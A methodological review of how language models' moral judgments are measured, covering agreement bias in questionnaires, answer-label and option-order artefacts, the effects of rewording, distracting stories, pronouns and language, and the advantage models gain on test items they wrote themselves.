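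The estimates assume that forward and reverse items are equally easy to agree with. A respondent can sensibly reject both "Disobedience is always wrong" and "Disobedience is never wrong", but the equations would count this as a bias towards disagreeing. If such wording shifts every model's answers by the same amount, it only adds the same bias to every model's estimate. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out item difficulty and any tendency to choose the extremes or the middle of the scale.

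### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The researchers presented each item in a fresh conversation, with the same wording people saw.

The inventory has nearly equal numbers of forward and reverse items, so respondents' mean scores on the two sets can be compared. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in agreement bias, the two means will rise and fall together, and the correlation will be positive. Across the five personality traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models.

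Under the equation, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation between respondents. For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.68 for models and −0.82 for people, so bias accounted for 84% of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. Across all five traits, the ranges were 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

These percentages describe differences within a group of models, so they don't mean that 81–90% of any one model's score is bias. The share can be high even if the bias is modest, because the models' traits barely differ. Excluding the five models that gave the same number for every item lowered the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which corresponds to shares of about 78–87%.

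Most models in the group were also small, since the open-weight ones had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, had weaker but still positive correlations. Their bias was about as large as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The problem is therefore probably smaller among leading models than in the headline figures, but ten models are too few to tell how much smaller.

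Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so the bias is differential. This also counts against sycophancy as the explanation, because sycophancy should push every model towards agreeing. Models could also be misreading negated statements, which are common among reverse items, but when Meyer and colleagues dropped the negated reverse items, the correlations changed by no more than 0.08.

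### Why consistent answers can mislead

Psychologists often check a questionnaire by testing whether respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. They usually summarize this with Cronbach's alpha, which equals nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) for n items with an average correlation of r. Researchers commonly take a value above about 0.8 as a sign that the items measure one thing.

Response bias can produce a high alpha by itself. Suppose one model answers 4 to everything and another answers 2 to everything. If the scale has only forward items, the first model scores higher on every item, so the items appear perfectly consistent. If half the items are reverse-keyed, recoding changes the first model's answers on those items to 2 and the second model's to 4. The forward and reverse items are then negatively correlated, and the scale no longer appears consistent.

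Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments, adding 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk to the five personality scales. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was −0.52 on one task. The models' answers were less consistent on instruments with a higher proportion of reverse items, with a correlation of −0.95. The correlation was −0.41 in people, whose answers remained consistent on balanced instruments.

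Reversing the whole answer scale did not remove the pattern. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for only half the items, so that evaluators would not have to write reversed statements, but they have not tested this. It should work for a model that favours a number or a position on the scale, but it would not help with one that favours the word "agree", because the word would move with the scale.

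### From personality to moral questionnaires

Meyer et al. measured personality and risk preference, and they say their results still need to be tested in other domains. Applying those results to moral questionnaires is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, since moral questionnaires often use the same agreement scales. Huang and Cheung et al. also found that the models they tested favoured particular answers to yes-or-no moral questions.

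The size of the effect is harder to predict because it varies by domain. On the study's index of average bias, models scored 0.51 for the risk instruments and 0.30 for personality. If models differ more in their moral stances than in their personalities, bias would account for a smaller share of the variation. An evaluator can check this by including equal numbers of forward and reverse moral items and calculating θ and b for each model.

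Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, provide more direct evidence. They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two scales that measure sexism and racism. In one test, they reversed the answer options to run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree." Each option kept its number, so a consistent model should have given the same answers, but most models changed many of theirs. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale, Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism scale, and both were also inconsistent on the moral questionnaire.

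Presenting the answer options in two orders detects a preference for a position on the list, but not acquiescence. A model that always chose "agree" would give the same answers in both orders and appear perfectly reliable, so detecting acquiescence requires reverse-keyed items.

### Do questionnaire scores predict advice?

Even an unbiased questionnaire would be of limited use if its scores were unrelated to what models do elsewhere. Jung and colleagues tested for such a relationship by asking the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure. GPT-4o then recorded whether the advice supported the moral value at stake. For instance, a model that advised against opposing the authority figure scored high on authority.

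If the questionnaire works, models that score high on a value should also give advice that supports it. The correlation between models' questionnaire rankings and their advice rankings was weak at best for purity, the moral result that Jung and colleagues highlight, and negative for sexism and racism. Models with low sexism scores tended to write reference letters with more gender stereotypes, and models with low racism scores tended to differentiate more between Black and white users when recommending neighbourhoods. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

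The purity result is weaker evidence than it may seem. With only 16 models compared, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 before a conventional test can distinguish it from zero. The advice scores also contain errors, since they depend on GPT-4o's judgement and the choice of dilemmas. A low correlation could therefore come from errors in either measure. Still, the result fits the gap that Nunes and colleagues found in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 between questionnaire answers and judgements of concrete cases.

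Some of the results supported the questionnaires' validity. In people, sexism correlates with racism, and respect for authority correlates with the protective, paternalistic form of sexism. Jung and colleagues found both patterns in the models, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.43. A general tendency to agree could contribute to such correlations, because it would raise scores on any two scales made up mostly of forward items. It would not readily explain the negative correlation (−0.37) between concern for fairness and hostile sexism, which also matches the human pattern.

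### Stable profiles

Other researchers have found that models' questionnaire profiles are stable and distinctive. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and scales of utilitarian judgement and moral disengagement. They repeated the set five times in English and five times in Chinese. Profiles from the same model resembled each other much more than profiles from different models did. Classifiers trained on four of the repeats identified which model had produced the ratings in the fifth with 81–83% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance.

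The questionnaires may not have measured each model's values. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) argue roughly that they do in *The Ethics Engine*, which presents software for giving psychological questionnaires to language models. They reason that patterns which stay the same within a model and differ between models are systematic expressions of values from training.

But a response bias can be as stable as a value, so stability doesn't distinguish them. If models A and B from the earlier example took the forward items again, they would score about 4.2 and 3.4 again, and a classifier could tell them apart every time although their traits are identical. Meyer and colleagues found that models' biases kept their direction and size, especially within one type of instrument. Shao and colleagues also showed that classifiers can identify models without any moral scores, with 67–78% accuracy, using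 only which items each model had left unanswered.

Response bias can't explain the whole profile, however. The models generally gave higher scores to fairness and preventing harm than to purity, authority and loyalty, and they rejected statements that endorsed cruelty. A uniform lean towards one end of the scale would not produce such contrasts between sets of forward items, so the models must have responded partly to the content. But they largely shared this pattern, so it doesn't show how one model differs from another.

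Differences between a model's scores may be safer to compare across models than the scores themselves. If the items for care and loyalty are all forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raises the score, subtracting a model's loyalty score from its care score cancels the agreement bias. An evaluator could then check whether one model rates care further above loyalty than another does. This works only if the bias is equally strong for both sets of items and neither score is close to an end of the scale.

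Unanswered items can also make models' scores harder to compare. After up to five attempts per item, 15% of answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were still missing, with higher rates for loyalty (27%) and purity (22%). Across all seven questionnaires, DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% of items unanswered and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 2%. Shao and colleagues averaged the answers each model gave, so two models' loyalty scores could be based on different statements. Refusals can also upset a questionnaire's balance of forward and reverse items for one model and not for another.

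Of the seven instruments, the moral questionnaire had the largest shift in scores when Shao and colleagues reworded their instructions without changing the meaning. They ran the two versions about two months apart, so updates to the models may have contributed to the shift. They describe the validity of human questionnaires for language models as provisional.

### Testing whether a model ranks moral values

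A forced choice between two wrongs avoids agreement bias, because a model that must say which is worse cannot agree with both. Wasson and colleagues used such choices to test for transitivity, the absence of cycles that would rule out any ranking of moral values.

Each set of choices covered violations of seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, which makes 21 pairs. Since models choose with some probability, Wasson and colleagues needed a rule for how much inconsistency to allow, and they tried three:

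- The weak test requires a single ranking that the model follows with a probability of at least one half on every pair.
- The strict test raises that probability to nine-tenths.
- The mixture test allows the model to draw on several rankings, as a model might if it represented more than one defensible moral outlook.

The mixture test can accept choices that the weak test rejects. Suppose a model picks X over Y 60% of the time, Y over Z 60% of the time, and Z over X 60% of the time. The majority choices form a cycle, but a model that switched between several rankings could produce these percentages.

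Of the 60 sets of choices from the five models, 36 passed the weak test, 8 the strict test and 13 the mixture test. No model passed any test on all its sets. Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values, since a process with no moral content could also produce a ranking.

Response bias is one such process. Suppose an evaluator lists the seven violations and, for every pair, shows the one higher on the list as Situation 1. A model that always answers "1" will rank the violations in the order of the list and pass the weak and strict tests perfectly without considering any of them. If the evaluator swaps every pair, the same model will produce the opposite ranking and pass again.

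With random placement, a model that always answered "1" would almost always fail. There are 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, fit a ranking.

Some of the published rankings seem to result from such a bias. In one block of scenarios, Llama 4 ranked sanctity violations as the worst and loyalty violations as the least bad. After the swap, its ranking was almost exactly reversed, with loyalty the worst and sanctity the least bad. The two rankings agree on only one of the 21 pairs. For each of the other 20, Llama 4 favoured the same label, "1" or "2", in both orders. Both sets of choices passed the weak test. Gemini and Grok each had two blocks with similar reversals.

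A model should therefore have to pass the test in both orders and produce the same ranking each time. Only 2 of the 30 combinations of model and block met this standard, both from GPT-5.2.

A ranking that stays the same after the swap may still not be a ranking of moral values. Wasson and colleagues took their scenarios from earlier research in which people had rated how wrong each act was, and in every block the violation of physical care had a higher wrongness rating than the violation of loyalty. In the most severe block, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. A model may judge the traps worse because that act is more serious, not because it gives care priority over loyalty in general.

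## Scenario wording, distracting details and language

The scenarios about the cat traps and the ambassador's joke differ in so many ways that an evaluator can't tell which difference a model responded to. Controlled rewriting narrows this down by applying the flip pair idea to the story instead of the question. The evaluator changes one feature of a scenario, such as the weather or the narrator's gender, and keeps the moral facts the same.

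The feature being tested has to vary independently of everything else. Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's self-driving-car study with Llama 2 7B on 50,000 scenarios and got virtually identical results, but they noticed that Takemoto's program had distributed the characters unevenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2". If choosing Case 1 saved the younger group in 60% of scenarios, for example, a model that always answered "Case 1" would save the young 60% of the time and appear to value youth.

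When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer had significant preferences on several dimensions and seemed to choose at random. The original result was reproducible, but it partly measured a preference for a label. The models understood the task, since they stayed highly accurate under different prompts when the scenario contained no dilemma, but their answers became unstable when values conflicted.

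### Subtracting chance variation

Before attributing a changed judgment to a rewrite, an evaluator has to subtract chance variation, as Libert and colleagues did for their paraphrases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) shows how easily this subtraction can go wrong. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

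Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times and took the most common verdict. They ran each rewritten post once and counted a flip when its verdict differed from the original's. Surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The three runs of the original disagreed in 8.3% of cases, so they concluded that the flips from surface edits were largely noise.

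However, three runs have more chances to disagree than a single comparison does. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts on a post and gives one of them with probability e. The probability that three runs are not unanimous is

3e(1 − e)

The probability that one further run differs from the majority of those three is

e(1 − e)[1 + 4e(1 − e)]

If e is 0.1, the first probability is 27% and the second is 12%. Whatever the value of e, the second is between one-third and two-thirds of the first. A disagreement rate of 8.3% therefore corresponds to a chance flip rate of about 2.8–5.5%, so the surface edits account for at least 2 of the 7.5 percentage points. The calculation is approximate because models could choose among more than two verdicts.

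| Model | Three runs disagree | Estimated chance flips | Flips from surface edits | Flips from perspective rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek had similar flip rates under surface edits, but chance explains at most 2.6 points of GPT-4.1's rate and could explain all of DeepSeek's. GPT-4.1 was therefore probably more sensitive to trivial edits, although its answers varied less when the scenario was repeated unchanged.

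An evaluator can avoid the approximation by running the original version a fourth time and comparing that verdict with the majority of the first three. This gives a chance flip rate calculated the same way as the rewritten version's flip rate, so the evaluator can subtract the chance rate from the rewritten version's rate.

A flip rate also doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Flips from surface edits went both ways in roughly equal numbers, so they would largely cancel out in a model's average severity. The perspective rewrites systematically shifted judgments away from blaming one party and towards blaming both or neither.

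### Narrator perspective

The perspective rewrites flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than chance can explain. The third-person version, which called the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3%, and the first-person version flipped 21.3%.

But the original posts were already in the first person, so a change of narrator can't explain the 21.3%. The first-person rewrite also removed the forum's slang, ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and came with different instructions and answer labels. The third-person rewrite had its own instructions and labels too. To isolate the effect of perspective, an evaluator would have to compare the two rewrites under the same labels. The 6-point gap between their flip rates doesn't measure that effect, because the two rewrites may have changed the models' judgments on different posts. The study is therefore strong evidence that the presentation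 of a dilemma affects the models' judgments, but much weaker evidence that the narrator's perspective does.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict, but one found unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. In one published example of the third-person version, "my ex" became "their partner".

### Emotional details

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed a short, unrelated story before each dilemma. Ten of the stories were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. In one pleasant story, you enjoy a quiet Saturday breakfast. In a neutral one, you brush out your hair after a party, and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man grabs your sleeve at a train station. The word "Later" then introduces the dilemma.

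Shaw and colleagues used dilemmas from MoralChoice in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, and they averaged over both option orders. The table gives the probability of choosing the action that follows the rule in clear-cut cases.

| Model | No added story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
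| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's rate fell by about 30 points with an unpleasant story, but a neutral story also lowered it by roughly 20, so only the remaining 9 can come from the unpleasant content. For Qwen, the neutral story made almost no difference and the unpleasant one lowered the rate by nearly 13 points. Emotion therefore swayed Qwen more than Llama, but without the neutral stories an evaluator would conclude that it swayed Llama most.

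GPT-4.1 changed by only about 1 point. Its score could have fallen a lot, though it could not have risen much. In ambiguous dilemmas, its rate was 71.7% after a neutral story and 70.0% after an unpleasant one. The other three models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so their large effects may not occur in leading models.

However, added text did affect GPT-4.1's answers in a separate test. Shaw and colleagues put the stories in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, and asked whether everyday actions were wrong. A neutral story raised GPT-4.1's probability of answering "It's wrong" from 29.0% to 35.5%, while an unpleasant one raised it only to 32.8%.

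Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it increased the effect in Gemma and Llama. Turning on reasoning reduced the effect in clear-cut cases but did not remove it.

### Pronouns and gender

Changing a pronoun is one of the smallest edits an evaluator can make. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) started with 550 sentences in which someone claims to deserve something, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." They wrote 26 variants of each by changing the grammatical person, number or gender marker, which gave 14,850 sentences including the originals. Nine models then labelled each sentence fair or unfair.

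The models generally judged third-person sentences fair most often and second-person sentences least often, and the difference reached 36 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B. Grammatical number had a smaller effect. Changing sentences from singular to plural lowered the share judged fair by 10.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it by 2.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The gap between those two models therefore differs by 12.7 points depending on whether the sentences are singular or plural.

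Most of the models judged sentences fair most often when they were about non-binary people, less often when they were about women, and least often when they were about men. For GPT-4o Mini, the share of sentences judged fair was 9.8 percentage points higher for non-binary people than for men. Fernandes and colleagues report much larger gaps for Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, with 29.5 points between non-binary people and men and 19.0 between non-binary people and women. These figures are identical for both models, which may be a copying error.

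Part of the non-binary effect may come from extra words. The third-person singular sentences mark men and women with "he" and "she" alone, but the non-binary version adds a phrase, as in "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise". The first- and second-person singular sentences allow a fairer comparison because all three genders have a matching phrase, such as "as a woman" or "as a non-binary person".

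### Instruction wording

An evaluator can also leave the scenario alone and reword the instructions. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four model families, using factual questions and statements about values and politics. It measured how often a reworded prompt produced the model's most common answer to the same question. With paraphrased instructions, this happened 93.8% of the time for factual questions and 88.8% for value statements. Replacing selected words with near-synonyms gave almost equal rates (93.8% and 93.3%), so a test that only swaps synonyms could miss that value statements are more sensitive to paraphrasing.

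The effect of wording also depends on the type of moral test. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about personal values and 15,000 multiple-choice scenarios based on Reddit posts. Each scenario offered four actions, each expressing a different value, such as security or benevolence. Five language models revised the instructions, giving five versions of each test. The coefficient of variation across versions (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 9.3% for the questionnaire scores and 2.5% for the scenario choices.

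The 9.3% and 2.5% figures are standard deviations as a percentage of the mean, not the share of answers that changed. For a questionnaire rating that averages 4, 9.3% is a standard deviation of 0.37 points. For a value that a model chooses 10% of the time, 2.5% is a quarter of a percentage point. The scenario figure also averages over far more questions, and changes in individual choices can cancel. If a new wording moves 500 choices from security to benevolence and another 500 in the opposite direction, neither value's frequency changes.

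A steady test is also of limited use for comparing models if they all get nearly the same result. In the scenario test, every pair of models had value profiles that correlated at 0.99 or higher. The questionnaire produced more varied profiles, and Gemini's had an average correlation of 0.70 with the others. The scenario test showed less variation both between wordings and between models, so an evaluator choosing between the tests would need to compare the two kinds of variation.

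Larger changes to the instructions had much larger effects in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 13% of Claude's verdicts and 30% of Qwen's. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 11% of Claude's verdicts and 39% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent model when the same prompt was repeated, so a model that is consistent across repeats can still change its verdicts when the instructions change. Turning on reasoning raised the proportion of Claude's verdicts that stayed the same across three versions of the instructions only from 67.8% to 69.2%.

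The researchers also gave the models the post with no instructions. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many answers offered only advice. Another model inferred the verdicts from the free text. Its categories matched those of each of two human annotators only about half the time, so classification errors may explain part of the fall.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

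Translating a dilemma is a more drastic rewrite, and it usually changes the language the model reasons in as well as the language of the story. If a model gives different verdicts in English and Chinese, an evaluator who has run only those two tests can't tell which change is responsible.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the language of the story from the language of the reasoning by adding mismatched conditions, in which models read an English story and reasoned in Chinese, or the reverse. They tested nine models in all four combinations on 847 English dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese ones.

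Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model blames the narrator when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r. The two effects are

story effect = ( |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| ) / 2

reasoning effect = ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| ) / 2

Three invented models show why the mismatched conditions are necessary.

| Story | Reasoning | Model A | Model B | Model C |
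|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| English | Chinese | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Chinese | English | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| **Story effect** | | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Reasoning effect** | | 10 points | 0 points | 10 points |

A responds only to the reasoning language and B only to the story language, but they look identical in ordinary English and Chinese tests because both blame the narrator 10 points less often in Chinese. C's two language effects cancel, so it looks unaffected by language and an evaluator would wrongly certify it as consistent.

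For the real models, the effect of the reasoning language averaged 7.2 percentage points and that of the story language 3.5. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she took a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and supported them when it reasoned in Chinese, regardless of the story's language.

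Since the formulas use absolute differences, random variation can only raise the averages. That would inflate both effects, so it doesn't readily explain why one is twice as large as the other. Translation errors could also bias the results, but Li and colleagues found a similar ratio when they used Google Translate instead of the language models' translations.

One instruction told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". This assigns an identity as well as a language, so some of the reasoning effect may come from the model playing a role. The method also controls only the reasoning that the model writes out, which may differ from the computation that produces the verdict.

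Li and colleagues also checked whether each model's balance between the two effects was the same in the English and Chinese dilemmas. They found that four of the nine models depended on context in a way that standard tests had missed. The difference may not be cultural, because the English dilemmas are mostly family conflicts and the Chinese ones are mostly conflicts with institutions.

### When is a change morally irrelevant?

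Controlled rewriting assumes that the altered feature should not affect the verdict, but that assumption is a moral claim. Kamal and colleagues point out that, on questions of value, a model may treat the wording as evidence of how it should respond.

Sometimes the assumption looks plainly wrong, as when one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. Other cases are debatable. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. He treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, which suggests the verdict should not change. But the new sentence shows he is less willing to reconsider,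 and many people would count that against him.

First-person narration raises a similar problem, because a narrator with a stake in the verdict may leave out damaging facts, which gives a reader some reason to discount the account. A neutral third-person version removes that reason. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their perspective rewrites can subtly change how much control the people involved seem to have had, how clear their intentions are and how close the reader feels to them.

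Shaw and colleagues tried to avoid such problems by excluding extreme events, such as the death of a relative, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties, but they concede that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. Their question, "Which of the following would you do?", is also ambiguous, because a model could take it as a request for a prediction. Qwen did so in one case, reasoning that an unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which has little bearing on what the user ought to do even if it helps predict what they will do.

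Studies have found that bilingual people sometimes give different moral judgements in a foreign language, and that pleasant smells can make people more helpful. But people may share the models' weakness, so finding similar reactions in people does not rule out bias in the models.

An evaluator can make the decision less arbitrary by stating before the test which morally relevant fact the feature might reveal, such as intent, consent or the risk of harm, and which way that fact should move the verdict. A systematic shift is probably an artefact if nobody can name such a fact, as with the weather in most stories, or if the shift is in the wrong direction.

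If there is a plausible reason for a gap in judgments between two versions, the evaluator can state the relevant fact in both. Suppose first-person narration matters because it reveals that the narrator meant well. Adding "I meant to help" to the first-person version and "She meant to help" to the third-person version should then shrink the gap. If the gap stays the same, the narrator's intent does not explain it.

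The effect should also depend on the story. A foul smell might matter in a quarrel about cleaning a shared flat, but not in a decision about whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. If a model becomes equally harsh in both cases, the smell's relevance doesn't explain the change. Comparing matched wordings can help in the same way. "As a man, I deserve a raise because I work hard" could mean that being a man is part of the justification, and a model might sensibly call that unfair. But it should then object equally to "as a woman" and "as a non-binary person", so that reading can't explain a difference between the three.

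A different verdict in Chinese might be justified if different norms apply, but those norms belong to the people in the story, so the evaluator can state where the events take place. An evaluator could set the paternity dispute in Chicago and in Chengdu, and present each version in both languages. If the verdict changes with the city, the model is taking account of local norms, but if it changes with the language, the effect is probably an artefact. When a story doesn't mention a place, its language is some evidence of where the people live, so a modest effect from the story's language may be reasonable. An effect from the language the model reasons in is harder to defend, because the story stays the same.

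These checks test whether a model responds to a reason, not whether the reason is good. People who fully understand the tea case can still disagree about whether the man's attitude affects his blame, so the evaluator should report the verdicts on each version separately. Suppose one model excuses him in both versions and another blames him only when he insists that he did nothing wrong. Averaging the versions would make the second model look moderately severe and hide the fact that only the second model considers his attitude.

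## Test items and run settings that favour particular models

Language models often write the scenarios for moral tests, and some evaluators then test a model on scenarios it wrote. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite Reddit posts for their study, but left it out of the comparison because it might have reacted to the style of its own prose. A test can also favour a model because of how the evaluator selects items, runs the models or handles missing answers.

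### How much a model gains from writing the test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models each write a maths test and a language-understanding test, then gave every test to all seven. Since some tests were harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of the group. They defined self-bias as

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

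The average was 0.103 for maths and 0.058 for language understanding. A model that matched the group average on the human-written maths test would therefore typically beat the group average by about 10% on a maths test it wrote itself.

Yuan and colleagues then estimated three causes separately. For style, they had each model paraphrase human-written questions. For subject matter, they used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of a person to reword and answer the questions each model wrote. For errors in the answer key, they had each model write the key to human-written questions.

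| Cause | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the model's own answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The causes of a model's advantage on tests it writes overlap, so their separate effects add up to more than the total advantage. The answer key matters most because, when the model takes the test, it tends to repeat the mistakes it made in the key. A moral dilemma without a key doesn't have this problem, so a model probably gains less from writing one, unless it also decides which option counts as honest or fair.

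In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. When a separate scoring program rated the translations, each model ranked higher on its own texts than on the others' texts, by 0.12 places for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT and 0.09 for Claude. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55 places.

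The advantage came partly from poor writing. About 22% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than their competitors did. Xu and colleagues found that writing was much more varied in widely used languages, so the advantage may be small for moral dilemmas in English and larger for tests in languages the models write badly.

### Evidence from moral and value questions

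The closest moral equivalent is *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models respond when a person's social roles make conflicting demands. GPT-4.1 wrote the scenarios. To check whether this favoured GPT-4.1, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a second version and ran some of the models on it. They reason that if GPT-4.1 had an advantage on the scenarios it wrote, it would have looked clearly more sensitive to the situation than the Gemini models did on them. They report that the rankings stayed much the same across the two versions.

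Huang and colleagues checked for the advantage within single questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote the possible actions for the Reddit scenarios and were also among the models tested. One question could contain options from both. Across four models, the researchers found no systematic preference for either writer's options. This is evidence against a preference shared by all the models, but it is more important to know whether GPT-4o chose its own options more often than Qwen chose them.

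A stable ranking across test sets is only limited evidence that neither set favours a particular model. *UniCode* (2025), a programming test, compared six models on problems written by o4-mini and by DeepSeek-R1, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.984. But suppose six models score 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on one set, and the third model gains 9 points on the other because it wrote the questions. The ranking doesn't change, and the correlation is still 0.98. When models differ widely in ability, an advantage for one of them barely lowers the correlation. Models often score much closer together on moral tests, where a 9-point gain could change the ranking.

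*RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, examined the effect of the model that writes those conversations separately. It replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer and ran the same 21 models again. It concluded that the bias affected only the model that had written the conversations and that the other rankings barely changed.

### Filtering and sampling

A model can also affect the test by filtering the items. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used only DeepSeek models to write and check programming problems, then tracked scores on 3,600 of them through each stage. The checking stage helped DeepSeek-R1, as the researchers had expected, but it helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. Filtering with one developer's models can therefore benefit other developers' models too.

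Filtering questions can put a model at a disadvantage. In *SOMA* (2026), a test of video understanding, Gemini 2.5 Flash both generated questions and took the test. To limit its influence, the researchers made it fill in fixed templates and used rules to take the answers from annotations that humans could check. They also removed any question that Gemini and at least one other model could answer without watching the video. This filter removes questions that Gemini could have guessed but leaves in those that only models not used for filtering could guess.

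Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded the model that wrote their rewrites, but they used one of the models under test, GPT-4.1, to choose a sample. For their tests of instruction wording, they selected 1,200 posts and rewrites so that GPT-4.1's initial verdicts were split equally among four categories. This sample works for comparing instructions within one model, but it would be a poor basis for comparing how severe the models are, because the sampling fixed GPT-4.1's initial mix of verdicts but not the other models'.

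### Recomputing the ranking without each model's items

If several models write the test items, the evaluator can check whether the ranking depends on any one writer's items. A leave-one-source-out test leaves out one writer's items, recomputes every score, and repeats this for each writer. Suppose models A, B and C each write 100 scenarios, and a model's score is the percentage of morally relevant facts it identifies.

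| Scenarios | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 82 | 72 | 65 |
| Written by B | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| Written by C | 70 | 72 | 68 |
| All | 74 | 73 | 66 |
| Without A's | 70 | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| Without B's | 76 | 72 | 66.5 |
| Without C's | 76 | 73.5 | 65 |

A leads overall only because of its own scenarios. Without them, B leads by 3.5 points, though B still benefits from its own scenarios. The fairest comparison uses only C's scenarios, where B leads by 2 points. A therefore does 12 points better against B on its own scenarios, where it leads by 10, than on neutral ones, where it trails by 2.

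If removing one model's test items changes the ranking, the cause could also be chance or a difference in topics. The evaluator can check for chance by removing random sets of items of the same size, and can limit differences in topic by giving every model that writes items the same outlines. Other models from the same developer may share the writing model's advantage, so the evaluator should also try removing all the items written by that developer's models.

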